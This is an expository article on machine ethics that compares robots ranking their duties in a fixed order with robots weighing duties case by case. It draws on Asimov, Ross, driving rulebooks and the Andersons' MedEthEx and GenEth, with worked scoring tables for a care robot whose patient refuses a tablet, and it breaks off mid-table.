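# Ranked Rules and Weighed Duties in Machines: Predictability, Verification and Accountability

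## Two ways to settle conflicts between duties

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines' own conduct ethically acceptable. Much of it concerns machines with more than one duty. A robot that helps in a nursing home should keep patients from harm and respect their decisions, but sooner or later a patient will decide on something harmful. The designer needs a method for settling this conflict. One method ranks the duties in a fixed order, so that a lower duty counts only when the higher ones don't settle the question. Another compares how strongly each duty applies in the particular case, and no duty always comes first.

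Both methods began outside engineering. A 1942 science-fiction story made ranking famous, and a 1930 book of moral philosophy did the same for weighing.

### Asimov's Three Laws

Asimov (1942), in *Runaround*, gave the first explicit statement of the Three Laws of Robotics, which his fictional engineers build into every robot's brain. Slightly reworded, they are:

1. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm.
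2. A robot must obey human orders, "except where such orders would conflict with the First Law".
3. A robot must preserve itself, provided that this does not bring it into conflict with either of the first two Laws.

The exception clauses rank the laws in a single order of priority. The Second Law gives way to the First, the Third gives way to both, and the First gives way to nothing. The size of the stakes does not affect this order. The laws as worded also do not require an order to have a good reason, and Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, points out that a robot apparently has to comply with an order to dismantle itself unless its destruction would harm somebody.

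An exception tied to one kind of act, such as "Do not lie, unless a lie would save a life", works differently. It settles only one particular conflict, so a designer who relies on such exceptions has to foresee each conflict. *Formal Raising* (2026), a recent design for ranked machines, rules them out. It keeps the protection of life and truthfulness as two independent properties with different priorities, and their order determines which takes precedence when they conflict.

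Ranking settles conflicts between Laws but not within one. For example, if two people give a robot opposite orders, both orders fall under the Second Law. Clarke's example for the First Law is Robbie, the robot in Asimov's earliest robot story, which snatches a girl out of the path of a tractor so fast that it knocks the breath out of her. The First Law covers harm from both the rough handling and the tractor, so Robbie has to compare how bad the two harms are. Clarke also points out that a robot must use judgement before it can apply any ranking, because it has to work out what counts as harm, an order, or even a human being.

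*Runaround* introduced the best-known ranking of duties in fiction, but its plot depends on a robot that weighs those duties against each other. Two engineers on Mercury send the robot, Speedy, to fetch selenium from a pool, and it fails to return. On a strict reading of the Laws, it should have walked straight in, since an order outranks self-protection. But in the story each Law sets up a graded "potential" in the robot's brain. The Second Law potential is weak because the engineer gave the order casually, and the Third is strong because Speedy is an expensive model and its makers had strengthened that Law. Corrosive gas surrounds the pool, and at a certain distance the two potentials balance exactly. Speedy circles there for hours, until one of the engineers walks out into lethal sunlight and the First Law potential breaks the deadlock.

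### Ross's prima facie duties

W. D. Ross (1877–1971) was a Scottish philosopher who thought that his rivals oversimplified moral life. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, a chapter of his book *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) describes someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose but could instead help the victims of an accident. Ross holds that helping the victims is right, but that the promise still counts even though it is outweighed.

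Ross calls a consideration of this sort a prima facie duty. It applies to an act because the act is of a certain kind, such as keeping a promise, and it would make the act one's actual duty if the act were not also of some other kind that matters morally. Ross apologized for the Latin, which means "at first sight". He meant a real feature of the situation that a weightier one can override, not an appearance that might disappear on inspection.

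Ross listed duties of fidelity (keeping promises), reparation for past wrongs, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and non-maleficence (not injuring others). He did not claim that the list was complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) counts only five of these duties as basic, because Ross later included justice and self-improvement under beneficence.

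According to Ross, a person ought, all things considered, to do the act with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness. He held that there are no general rules for estimating how stringent the duties are relative to one another. Instead, a person studies the situation until they form a "considered opinion (it is never more)" about which duty is more pressing. He compared this to judging a poem, where a reader can see particular beauties and defects but can't logically deduce a verdict on the whole from them.

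Ross's duties have typical weights, so weighing them without a rule is not arbitrary. He thought the duty not to injure was in general more binding than the duty to do good, and that promises normally come before benevolence. But he denied that any duty comes first whatever the stakes. Suppose that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would produce 1,001 units for somebody else. Ross thought the one extra unit would not justify breaking the promise, though a much greater gap might. He assumed that good comes in definite amounts, but not that people can measure those amounts exactly. Anyone who programs a machine to weigh duties has to face this difficulty.

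The standard complaint about Ross's approach is that it doesn't say how to weigh duties against each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that the political philosopher John Rawls called a theory without a way to weigh its principles "half a conception". His own two principles of justice stand in lexicographic order, the strict form of ranking, which compares options on the first criterion and goes on to the next only if they tie, as a dictionary orders words. A follower of Ross can answer that such an order would forbid even a trivial violation of rights that would enormously benefit the worst off. The complaint is more serious for machines, because a program has no intuition to consult. Anderson and Anderson, in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, accept Ross's approach for machines but hold that it needs a decision principle, an explicit formula or set of clauses for determining which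 of two actions is preferable, and they have used machine learning to find one.

An engineer who takes duties from Ross's theory can still rank them instead of weighing them. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot controller whose designers started from a version of Ross's theory and then put principles such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property" in a fixed total order.

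### Duties in the design and duties in the machine

Many machines behave acceptably without any method for resolving conflicts between duties. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher James Moor distinguishes implicit from explicit ethical agents, a distinction the field still uses. An implicit agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. For example, a cash machine pays out the right amount and caps daily withdrawals, and an aircraft's warning device alerts the pilot when the ground is near. A tablet dispenser that physically cannot release a double dose would also be implicit. An explicit agent processes ethical information about varied situations and works out a resolution when principles conflict. A robot that represents harm and autonomy as separate considerations and computes what to do when they clash would be explicit, whether it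 ranks them or weighs them. Moor puts Asimov's robots in the explicit class.

The line between implicit and explicit ethical agents is not sharp. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, accepts that the difference may sometimes be only a matter of degree. Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, make the more fundamental objection that Moor's test requires examining the machine's internal logic, which may not be possible for complex systems. They define the two classes from an observer's standpoint. An agent meets an expectation implicitly if it is unable to violate that expectation. It counts as explicit if some theory of ethical action predicts its behaviour better than any rival theory and nobody can guarantee that it will always comply.

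If an implicit agent fails, the failure is evidence of a defect, and ordinary product liability applies. For an explicit agent, they argue, no one can promise that certain behaviours will never occur, so verification has to show instead that the machine always takes certain considerations into account. On their definition, though, a robot that receives a table of numbers and calculates the best option from it is merely implicit, even if the numbers represent ethical values. Most of the ranked and weighing machines that engineers can examine would also be implicit. Moor's sense is more useful for comparing the two methods, because if unpredictability is part of what "explicit" means, explicit machines are unpredictable by definition.

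### The claim and its terms

The usual case for ranking concedes something to weighing, and it bundles together several assertions:

- People can foresee more easily what a ranked machine will do.
- Engineers can verify a ranked machine more easily, ideally by proof.
- When something has gone wrong, a ranked machine makes it easier to hold someone to account.
- A weighing machine gives better verdicts in dilemmas, but opaque ones, which are hard to certify and easy to rationalize.

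To rationalize is to justify a verdict with a reason that did not produce it. Anderson and Anderson say that people who rely on intuition to choose between duties are likely to do this, stressing whichever duty lets them do what suits them. This may or may not apply to a machine with no interests of its own.

Any of the four assertions could be true while the others are false, so their terms need to be kept distinct. Predictability is how well a particular person, with particular information, can foresee what the machine will do. A programmer with the code and the sensor readings can work out the output of almost any fixed program, given time, but a patient who knows only that "safety comes first" may be unable to predict whether the robot will call a nurse.

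Verification means showing that a system meets its specification. Formal verification does this by mathematical proof or exhaustive checking. The most popular kind, according to Charisi and colleagues, is model checking, in which a computer tests a formal requirement against every possible execution of the system. Validation means showing that the specification is the right one. Suppose a nursing home specifies that its robot must notify a nurse whenever a patient misses a vital dose. A proof that it always does so verifies the robot. But if the residents and their doctors believe that a competent adult may refuse even a vital dose, the specification is wrong even though the robot meets it.

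Researchers use different methods for verification and validation. For verification, *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes one group that ran a robot's ethical decision component through a model checker. For validation, it describes the "ethical Turing test" that the Andersons advocate, which gives the same dilemmas to the machine and to an ethicist and counts how often their answers agree. Passing one test gives no assurance about the other, so a proof that a robot obeys its ranked rules doesn't show that the ranking gives good verdicts.

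Auditability is how well an outsider can establish afterwards what the machine decided, on what information and by what rule. Charisi and colleagues endorse a robot equivalent of the flight data recorder for this purpose. They also distinguish transparency from accountability, which requires an identified person or body to answer for what the machine did. A log might show that the robot called a nurse because its estimate of harm had passed the threshold at which a rule starts to count. But it would not settle whether the manufacturer that set the threshold or the home that bought the robot and left the threshold unchanged must answer for that decision.

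Much of the evidence conflates the choice between ranking and weighing duties with the choice between written rules and learned behaviour. Charisi and colleagues, for example, argue that explicit, rule-based methods allow engineers to verify a system before they deploy it, whereas learned systems are like black boxes and are hard to certify. But a machine can weigh duties with one short, fixed formula, and a machine that follows ranked rules can depend on a learned vision system to detect whether a person is in danger.

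### A patient refuses a tablet

An invented case makes the two methods easy to compare. A care robot brings a patient a pill, and the patient refuses it. The robot can accept the refusal, remind the patient later, or notify a nurse. Three duties bear on the choice: preventing harm, respecting the patient's autonomy, and doing good. Each option gets a score on each duty, using the scale Anderson and Anderson applied to a doctor whose patient turns down treatment. Scores run from −2 for a strong violation to 2 for strong satisfaction, with −1 and 1 for weaker violation and satisfaction, and 0 for a duty that is not involved.

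Suppose first that the dose matters little:

| Option | Preventing harm | Respecting autonomy | Doing good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accept the refusal | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Remind later | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Notify a nurse | 1 | −2 | 1 |

Accepting the patient's decision fully respects the patient but allows a little avoidable harm and loses a little benefit. Reminding the patient later applies mild pressure. Calling the nurse bypasses the patient.

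Now suppose that the dose is vital:

| Option | Preventing harm | Respecting autonomy | Doing good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accept the refusal | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| Remind later | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Notify a nurse | 2 | −2 | 2 |

Here delay itself does some damage, so even the reminder violates the duties to prevent harm and to do good. The autonomy column is the same in both tables because the patient's right to refuse is no weaker when the tablet matters more. Preventing harm and doing good have equal scores in every row, so the conflict is between those two duties together and autonomy. No option scores best on all three duties in either table, so the robot needs a method for choosing an action from each table's nine scores.

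## How a ranked set of rules picks an action

A designer who wants the care robot to rank its duties has to put them in an order. Suppose that preventing harm comes first, respecting autonomy second and doing good third. The robot then picks an action by elimination:

1. It keeps the options with the highest score on preventing harm and drops the rest.
2. If more than one option is left, it keeps those with the highest score on respecting autonomy.
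3. If there is still more than one, it keeps those with the highest score on doing good. Options that survive all three steps have identical scores on every duty, so it doesn't matter which one the robot takes.

The surviving option is the best one under lexicographic ordering. In symbols, let s₁(x) be option x's score on the highest duty, s₂(x) its score on the next, and so on. Option x beats option y if there is a duty k such that

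sₖ(x) > sₖ(y), and sᵢ(x) = sᵢ(y) for every duty i that ranks above k.

The size of the gap on duty k doesn't matter, and neither do the scores on lower-ranked duties. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition for self-driving cars, except that its scores measure how badly a path violates each rule, so lower is better.

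When the dose matters little, the three options score −1, 0 and 1 on preventing harm, so only notifying a nurse remains after the first step. When the dose is vital, the scores are −2, −1 and 2, and the robot again notifies a nurse. Accepting the refusal scores 2 on autonomy in both tables, so if the designer ranks autonomy first instead, the robot accepts the refusal even when the patient badly needs the tablet.

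In all four cases the robot stops after the first duty, because no two options tie on it. Three duties can be ranked in six orders. The four that start with preventing harm or doing good lead to a call to the nurse in both tables, and the two that start with autonomy lead to acceptance in both. No order produces a reminder, because a strict ranking can only select an option that is best on the first duty, and reminding the patient later is a compromise that isn't best on any of them.

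### Good enough on the first duty

A designer can make the ranking less strict by setting a floor, the lowest score on the first duty that counts as good enough. Options at or above the floor count as tied, and the robot uses the next duty to choose between them. If no option reaches the floor, the robot takes whichever comes closest.

Suppose that any harm score of 0 or more is good enough. When the dose matters little, reminding (0) and notifying (1) both pass, and reminding wins because it scores better on autonomy. When the dose is vital, only notifying passes. The robot now reminds the patient about the minor dose and calls a nurse about the vital one, which many people would think sensible. Other floors give other verdicts:

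| Harm score that counts as good enough | Minor dose | Vital dose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 or more | Notify a nurse | Notify a nurse |
| 0 or more | Remind later | Notify a nurse |
| −1 or more | Accept the refusal | Remind later |
| −2 or more | Accept the refusal | Accept the refusal |

The ranking is the same in every row. A nursing home could truthfully tell residents that its robot puts preventing harm first, then autonomy, then doing good, and the robot might still accept every refusal. To set the floor, the designer has to judge how much harm to tolerate for the sake of the patient's autonomy. This looks much like weighing, although the designer does it once, in advance.

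Floors have the same power in driving. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, describes a car that is approaching pedestrians on a pavement at 15 metres per second. Avoiding a collision ranks first and keeping to the lane second, with traffic flow and passenger comfort below them. Two of the car's options rule out a collision: it can brake hard to a stop, or it can keep its speed and move one metre out of its lane. If the designer tolerates less than a metre of deviation, the car brakes. If the designer tolerates a metre or more, the car moves over, because it then violates no rule at all. (Whether it needs to do either depends on another threshold, the risk of collision that counts as acceptable.)

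### Near-ties and circular verdicts

Strict ranking has another problem when scores come from measurements, because a tiny difference can decide the outcome. Halder and colleagues give the example of two paths, one with violation scores of 3.005 on the higher rule and 100 on the lower, and the other with 3.006 and 2. The first path wins because it is better by 0.001 on the higher rule, and its much larger violation of the lower rule doesn't count.

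An obvious remedy is a tolerance band: if two scores are close enough, treat them as tied and go on to the next duty. This sounds like a floor, but a floor compares each option with a fixed value, whereas a band compares the options with each other. The difference matters. Take the table for the minor dose, and suppose that harm scores no more than one point apart count as tied:

- Accepting (−1) and reminding (0) tie on harm. Accepting wins on autonomy, by 2 to 1.
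- Reminding (0) and notifying (1) tie on harm. Reminding wins on autonomy, by 1 to −2.
- Accepting (−1) and notifying (1) are two points apart, so notifying wins on harm.

Accepting beats reminding, reminding beats notifying, and notifying beats accepting, so no option is best. A program that compares two options and then compares the winner with the third will return an answer, but the answer depends on which pair it compares first. If it starts with accepting and reminding, it notifies a nurse. If it starts with reminding and notifying, it accepts the refusal, and if it starts with accepting and notifying, it reminds the patient. An engineer who re-sorted the list of options could change what the robot does without changing the duties, the scores or the ranking.

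The psychologist Amos Tversky studied this kind of rule in 1969 under the name "lexicographic semiorder". He found that some people's choices between gambles were circular in this way.

The designer could instead measure the band from the best available score and keep every option within one point of it. For the minor dose, that leaves notifying and reminding, and the robot reminds. This version always picks an option, but its choice depends on what else is available. If no nurse is on duty, the robot can't notify one, so the best harm score is now 0. Accepting the refusal is within one point of that, and the robot accepts. Its choice has changed because it lost an option that it wasn't going to take. With a floor of 0, it would remind the patient whether or not a nurse was on duty.

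A floor can't produce a circle, because each option's scores stay the same whatever it is compared with. The floor only replaces every score above it with the floor value, and the robot then compares the new scores lexicographically as before. Wongpiromsarn proves that the same holds for ranked driving rules when outcomes are uncertain and each rule has its own acceptable level of risk.

Sorting violations into fixed intervals also prevents circular rankings, because a path's interval does not depend on which path it is compared with. Halder and colleagues use numbered bins, so that exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 or by 1 km/h might count as the same and exceeding it by 10 km/h as much worse. But bins can reverse the exact ranking of two paths. In one of their examples, two paths for overtaking a broken-down vehicle fall into the same bin for progress. The exact ranking puts the path that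 makes slightly more progress first, while the binned ranking puts the one that violates the lane rule less first. Finer bins reduce this effect. In tests on 10,000 random problems with eight ranked rules, the average excess violation fell steeply as the number of bins grew.

### Weights that behave like a ranking

Ranking and weighing overlap, because weights can sometimes reproduce a ranking exactly. Suppose the care robot multiplies each option's harm score by 25, its autonomy score by 5 and its score for doing good by 1, then picks the option with the highest total. For the minor dose, accepting gets −16, reminding 5 and notifying 16. For the vital dose, the totals are −42, −21 and 42. The robot notifies a nurse both times, as it would under a strict ranking that puts harm first.

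This holds for any allowed scores, not just those in the two tables. Scores are whole numbers from −2 to 2, so two options can differ by at most 4 points on any duty. Autonomy and doing good together can therefore shift the total by at most 5 × 4 + 1 × 4 = 24, which is less than the 25 that a single point of harm is worth. Likewise, a 4-point difference in doing good can't make up for one point of autonomy, which is worth 5. The weights work like place values in base five, where a bigger leading digit always makes a bigger number.

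Halder and colleagues use this trick with powers of two. Their overtaking example ranks avoiding a collision first, making progress second and staying in lane third, and gives the binned violations weights of 32, 4 and 1. The best path has a violation score of 1 for progress and 1 for the lane rule, so its weighted total is 4 + 1 = 5. A path that stays in lane but makes little progress totals 20, and one that causes a collision totals 48. They prove that such totals always put paths in the same order as the ranking of the binned scores.

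Weights can't always reproduce the ranking when scores can take any value. Suppose one option is 0.1 better than another on harm and a full point worse on autonomy. The ranking prefers the first option, but weights of 25 on harm and 5 on autonomy favour the second, because the first gains 2.5 on harm and loses 5 on autonomy. A larger weight on harm would correct the order for this pair, but the same problem would recur for a pair with a smaller difference in harm. *Lexicographic Descent* (Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues, 2024) states that sufficiently unequal weights give the right order for any two options, but that in general no finite weights do so for all options at once.

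The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no formula, however complicated, can reproduce a lexicographic order on two continuous scores by giving each option a single real number. If such numbers existed, two options with the same harm score but different autonomy scores would have different numbers, with a gap between them. Since harm comes first, the gaps for different harm scores couldn't overlap. Each gap would contain at least one fraction that no other gap contained, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as harm scores. But the harm scores are uncountable and the fractions are countable, so the numbers can't exist.

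A real computer stores only finitely many digits, so suitable weights exist, but they may have to be enormous. Penlington and colleagues warn that very unequal weights make the usual optimization software numerically unstable.

When scores are coarse, a machine that ranks and a machine that weighs can behave identically in every possible case. Anything that makes the ranked one easier to predict or verify must therefore come from the pattern that the ranking imposes, which a designer can also impose with weights, and not simply from the lack of weights.

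### Rulebooks for automated driving

Engineers have taken ranked rules furthest in self-driving cars. A car has to reconcile far more than three duties, and nobody has a convincing complete ranking of them. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at the self-driving car company nuTonomy proposed a format that allows for an incomplete ranking.

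They define a rule as a function that gives every possible outcome a violation score, with zero for full compliance. They advise against scores that only record whether the car broke the rule. A useful score for a speed limit is the time the car spends above it, perhaps multiplied by the largest excess. For collisions with people, they suggest the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid a crash will at least brake. The scheme doesn't forbid any outcome outright, since a car that faces only terrible outcomes still has to pick one.

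A rulebook is a set of such rules together with a pre-order, which is a ranking that may have gaps. One rule can rank above another, two rules can rank equally, or they can be incomparable, meaning the rulebook doesn't rank them against each other. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more than the other does, it violates some higher-ranking rule less. If the rules are ranked from top to bottom with no ties or gaps, this reduces to lexicographic ordering.

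Censi and colleagues illustrate the idea with a car that finds an obstacle in its lane. It has four possible paths, with these violation scores:

| Path | Obstacle blocks it | Crosses the lane boundary | Passes too close | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second shortest |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 | Second longest |
| d | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

Getting past the obstacle ranks highest and taking a short path ranks lowest. Staying in lane and keeping clear of the obstacle both fall in between, but are not ranked against each other.

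Path a is the shortest, but it loses to all the others because the obstacle blocks it and the rule against hitting the obstacle outranks every other rule. Paths c and d differ only in length, so c, the shorter one, beats d. Path b stays in the lane but passes close to the obstacle, while c leaves the lane and gives the obstacle plenty of room. Path b therefore violates the clearance rule more than c does, and c violates the lane rule more than b does. No higher-ranked rule makes up for either violation, so neither path is at least as good as the other, and the rulebook does not settle the choice between them.

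Censi and colleagues deliberately leave the ranking incomplete so that regulators can settle the most important priorities after a public debate and manufacturers can fill in the rest. Filling in a gap is called refining the rulebook. If the manufacturer ranks the lane rule above clearance, the order from best to worst becomes b, c, d, a. If clearance ranks higher, it becomes c, d, b, a. In both orders, c still ranks above d and a still comes last. Censi and colleagues prove that adding a priority between two rules, adding a new rule at the very bottom, or merging rules of equal rank into one never reverses a preference that the rulebook already implied.

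Merging equally ranked rules can reintroduce weights, because one permitted method is to add their scores with positive weights. Censi and colleagues did this for a car that has to change lanes shortly before a junction, with a stationary vehicle in its way. They combined a penalty for changing lanes too near the junction with a penalty for sharp turning, and the car's path depended on the weight of the turning penalty.

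The order of the rules can change which action the planner picks. In another test, the planning software's data showed two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead and moving slowly towards the car, which was going too fast to stop. With one rule that covered all collisions equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane and hit the vehicle there, since this gave it more distance to brake. Censi and colleagues then split the rule in two and ranked avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding those that somebody else had caused. With this ranking, the planner stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way, which made the impact faster but meant that the collision was not the car's fault.

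NuTonomy's own software had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen ranked groups, and they considered every priority open to debate except putting human safety first. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, lets the order of the groups change with the context, even for the same car, so somebody has to specify when each order applies. An ambulance on duty, for example, may put progress above the rules on road use and temporarily drive against traffic.

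### Searching for the best path

A rulebook only compares the paths it is given, but a moving car has to find a good path among infinitely many, about ten times a second.

Planners usually start by completing the ranking, so that for any two rules, either one outranks the other or they rank equally. Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021) require this in *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*. Their planner first tries to satisfy every rule. If that is impossible, it relaxes the lowest-ranking rules and tries again, moving up the ranking until it finds a solution. An examiner can use the same method after a test drive, and fail the car if the planner finds a path that would have violated the ranked rules less than the one the car took.

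The textbook method follows the elimination procedure directly. It minimizes violations of the top rule, then minimizes violations of the second without increasing violations of the first, and so on. It has to solve one optimization problem per rule, each with more constraints than the last. Halder and colleagues judged that impractical for their rules, so they used powers of two to turn the ranking into a single total. They also want a safety operator or an automatic check to approve any plan that breaks rules on purpose, with a fail-safe manoeuvre as the fallback.

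Going rule by rule can also produce bad driving. Real planners search step by step from a starting point, and a planner that starts by optimizing only for the top rule can settle on a path from which it can't improve its results on the lower rules. Penlington and colleagues instead put all the rules in one weighted sum and shrink the weights of the lower ones towards zero during the search. They compared the two methods on 15 variants of a scene in which a car cuts in and brakes to join a traffic jam. Passing the jam was better under the ranking, because arriving on time ranked above staying in lane. The rule-by-rule planner stayed behind the other car in all 15 variants. The planner with shrinking weights changed lanes in 14, and its result was better under the ranking in 13. In one of the remaining two, it briefly broke the speed limit, and in the other, the car cutting in pushed it onto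 the hard shoulder. In 150 ordinary traffic scenes, the two methods tied 117 times.

Some engineers give up strict priority to make planning faster. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, group their rules into four tiers: safety, traffic regulations, comfort and efficiency. Each tier has a far larger penalty weight than the next. They call this a bias towards the higher tiers, not a lexicographic ordering, because a large enough gain in a lower tier can still outweigh a violation in a higher one. This applies even to collision avoidance, which is enforced only by a very large penalty. The planner also squares each violation before weighting it, so very small violations add almost no penalty.

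The planner typically needs 28 milliseconds to produce a new plan, and it logs how far each plan violates each rule. Hajieghrary and colleagues ran it on 150 recorded traffic scenes and compared it with a replay of the human drivers' actions. Averaged over 16 rules on safety and traffic law, the planner's compliance was almost identical to the drivers'. But its compliance with the speed limit and with two rules about staying on suitable road surface was 2.1 to 2.9 percentage points lower, mostly because of the hardest scenes.

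Another recent planner, described in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026), keeps the strict order and gives each rule a floor, which is an acceptable level of risk. Once an option meets that level, the planner does not try to reduce the risk further. It divides the range of possible driving policies into boxes and tests the policy at the centre of each. From that result and a known limit on how quickly risk can change, it calculates the lowest and highest risk possible within the box. It then discards boxes that can't contain the best policy and splits the most uncertain of those that remain. When the time for one rule runs out, it moves on to the next.

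The planner returns a policy and, for each rule, a guaranteed bound on how far that policy falls short of the best one still available when the search reached that rule. The guarantee holds only if risk changes no faster than the planner assumes. If the planner moves on before finding the exact optimum for a higher rule, it keeps every policy that violates that rule no more than the best one found so far, then uses the lower rules to choose among them. The chosen policy may therefore do worse on the higher rule than the optimum, but only by as much as the bound allows. More computing time reduces this shortfall.

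## How a machine weighs duties against one another

Ross left the final verdict to human judgement, so a machine that weighs duties needs some other way to reach one. Designers have tried three methods: giving each duty a numerical weight and adding up the scores, having a program learn an explicit principle from cases that ethicists have decided, and training a neural network on examples to do the weighing itself.

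### Adding up the scores

The simplest weighted sum gives all three of the care robot's duties a weight of 1. The totals are then:

| Option | Minor dose | Vital dose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept the refusal | −1 + 2 − 1 = 0 | −2 + 2 − 2 = −2 |
| Remind later | 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 | −1 + 1 − 1 = −1 |
| Notify a nurse | 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 | 2 − 2 + 2 = 2 |

The robot reminds the patient about the minor dose and notifies a nurse about the vital one. No strict ranking of the three duties produces both decisions, but a ranking with a minimum of 0 for preventing harm does.

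If preventing harm and doing good each keep a weight of 1, any autonomy weight between ⅔ and 2 gives the same verdicts as equal weights. Below ⅔, the robot notifies a nurse in both cases, and above 2, it accepts the refusal in both, as it does under the strict rankings.

Equal weights can still favor one value over another, depending on how the designer divides up the duties. Preventing harm and doing good have the same scores in both tables, so the patient's welfare counts twice and autonomy once. If the designer merges these two duties into a single duty of welfare, also with a weight of 1, accepting and reminding tie for the minor dose and all three options tie for the vital one, even though the patient and the tablet are the same.

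### Learning a principle from ethicists' verdicts

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, looked for cases in which ethicists agree on the right action, and had a program work out a principle that would produce those verdicts. They did this because they did not want to choose weights by hand.

Their first such program, MedEthEx, gives advice on one kind of dilemma. A competent adult has refused a treatment, and a health worker must accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. Each action gets a score from −2 to 2 for preventing harm and another for doing good. On autonomy, trying again always scores −1, while accepting scores 2 if the refusal is fully autonomous and 1 if it isn't. A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation adequately and is free enough from outside pressure and internal constraints such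 as pain or irrational fear.

There are 18 possible cases, combining three levels of harm at stake, three of benefit and two of autonomy. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes how the program was trained on four of these cases. The numbers below are the better action's score minus the other action's score.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Better action | Preventing harm | Doing good | Autonomy |
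| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An antibiotic for a probably fatal infection, because of long-standing religious beliefs | Accept | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| A drug that only eases the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours about its safety | Accept | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, because the patient denies having cancer | Try again | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Simple surgery to remove a disfiguring growth, because of depression | Try again | 0 | 4 | −2 |

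The program uses inductive logic programming, a machine-learning technique that searches for logical rules covering all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Swapping the two actions in each case provides the negative examples. From these eight examples, MedEthEx learned that one action is preferable to another if at least one of these clauses is true:

- It is at least 3 points better on autonomy.
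- It is at most 1 point worse on preventing harm, 3 points worse on doing good and 1 point worse on autonomy.
- It is at least 1 point better on preventing harm and at most 2 points worse on autonomy.
- It is at least 3 points better on doing good and at most 2 points worse on autonomy.

Under the principle, the health worker should challenge a refusal only if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or lose a large benefit. The principle also settles the 14 cases that the program was not trained on. Across all 18 cases, the health worker should accept the refusal in 11 and challenge it in 7.

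The first clause works like a ranking. If the difference in autonomy is large enough, the other two duties don't count. In the care robot's table for the vital dose, accepting the refusal scores 4 points higher on autonomy than notifying a nurse. A robot that had only these two options and followed the MedEthEx principle would accept the refusal, whereas equal weights would make it notify the nurse. A machine that weighs duties can still give one duty absolute priority if the experts it learned from do so.

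### Why fixed weights failed

Anderson and colleagues rejected weighted sums because they found that fixed weights could not express how the duties are related. Two of the training cases are enough to see the problem. Call the weights *h* for preventing harm, *g* for doing good and *a* for autonomy. To accept the refusal of the antibiotic, a weighted sum needs

3*a* > 4(*h* + *g*),

so autonomy must weigh more than four thirds of the other two together. To try again with the chemotherapy, it needs

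2(*h* + *g*) > 2*a*,

so autonomy must weigh less than the other two together. No positive weights meet both conditions.

This argument depends on the scale. The ethicists treat a fully autonomous refusal as decisive even when the patient will die, but on the Andersons' scale it scores only one point more than a confused one. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scores 8 instead of 2, and the weights are 5 for preventing harm, 3 for doing good and 4 for autonomy, the weighted sum gives the same verdict as the learned principle in all 18 cases. So a sum can reproduce the ethicists' judgements, but only if somebody already knows where those judgements change sharply and stretches the scale at that point. The learning program found that point from the cases and put it in a clause that a doctor can read.

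### From advice to action

The Andersons next used the MedEthEx principle in EthEl, a system that reminds elderly patients to take their medicine. In EthEl, notifying an overseer, such as a doctor, takes the place of trying again. The overseer enters when the dose is due, how much harm missing it could do, how many hours that harm would take to occur, and the same information about the benefit. As the hours pass, the scores for reminding rise and the scores for not reminding fall, and EthEl issues a reminder once the principle favours it. If the patient ignores the reminders, EthEl uses the same method to decide when to notify the overseer. The Andersons reported in Scientific American that they had built a robot that uses this method to decide how often to remind a patient.

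In both systems, the designers chose the duties and the scale beforehand. Anderson and Anderson (2011), in *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics*, proposed that the machine learn these too, through a dialogue with ethicists. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that does this. An ethicist enters a case, names the features that matter and their degree, and says which action is better. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the program detects the contradiction, and the ethicist has to correct a verdict, add a feature that distinguishes the cases, or use a finer scale.

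Their main example is a car that can take control from its driver. There are five duties: preventing a collision, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit, and preventing imminent harm to people. The ethicist supplies six cases, and the numbers are again the better action's score minus the other's:

| What the driver is doing | Better action | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed | Harm |
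| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Moving into a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave control | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Drifting in and out of lane with nothing ahead | Take control | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Speeding to get a passenger to hospital | Leave control | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 4. Braking for a bale of hay with a vehicle close behind | Take control | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
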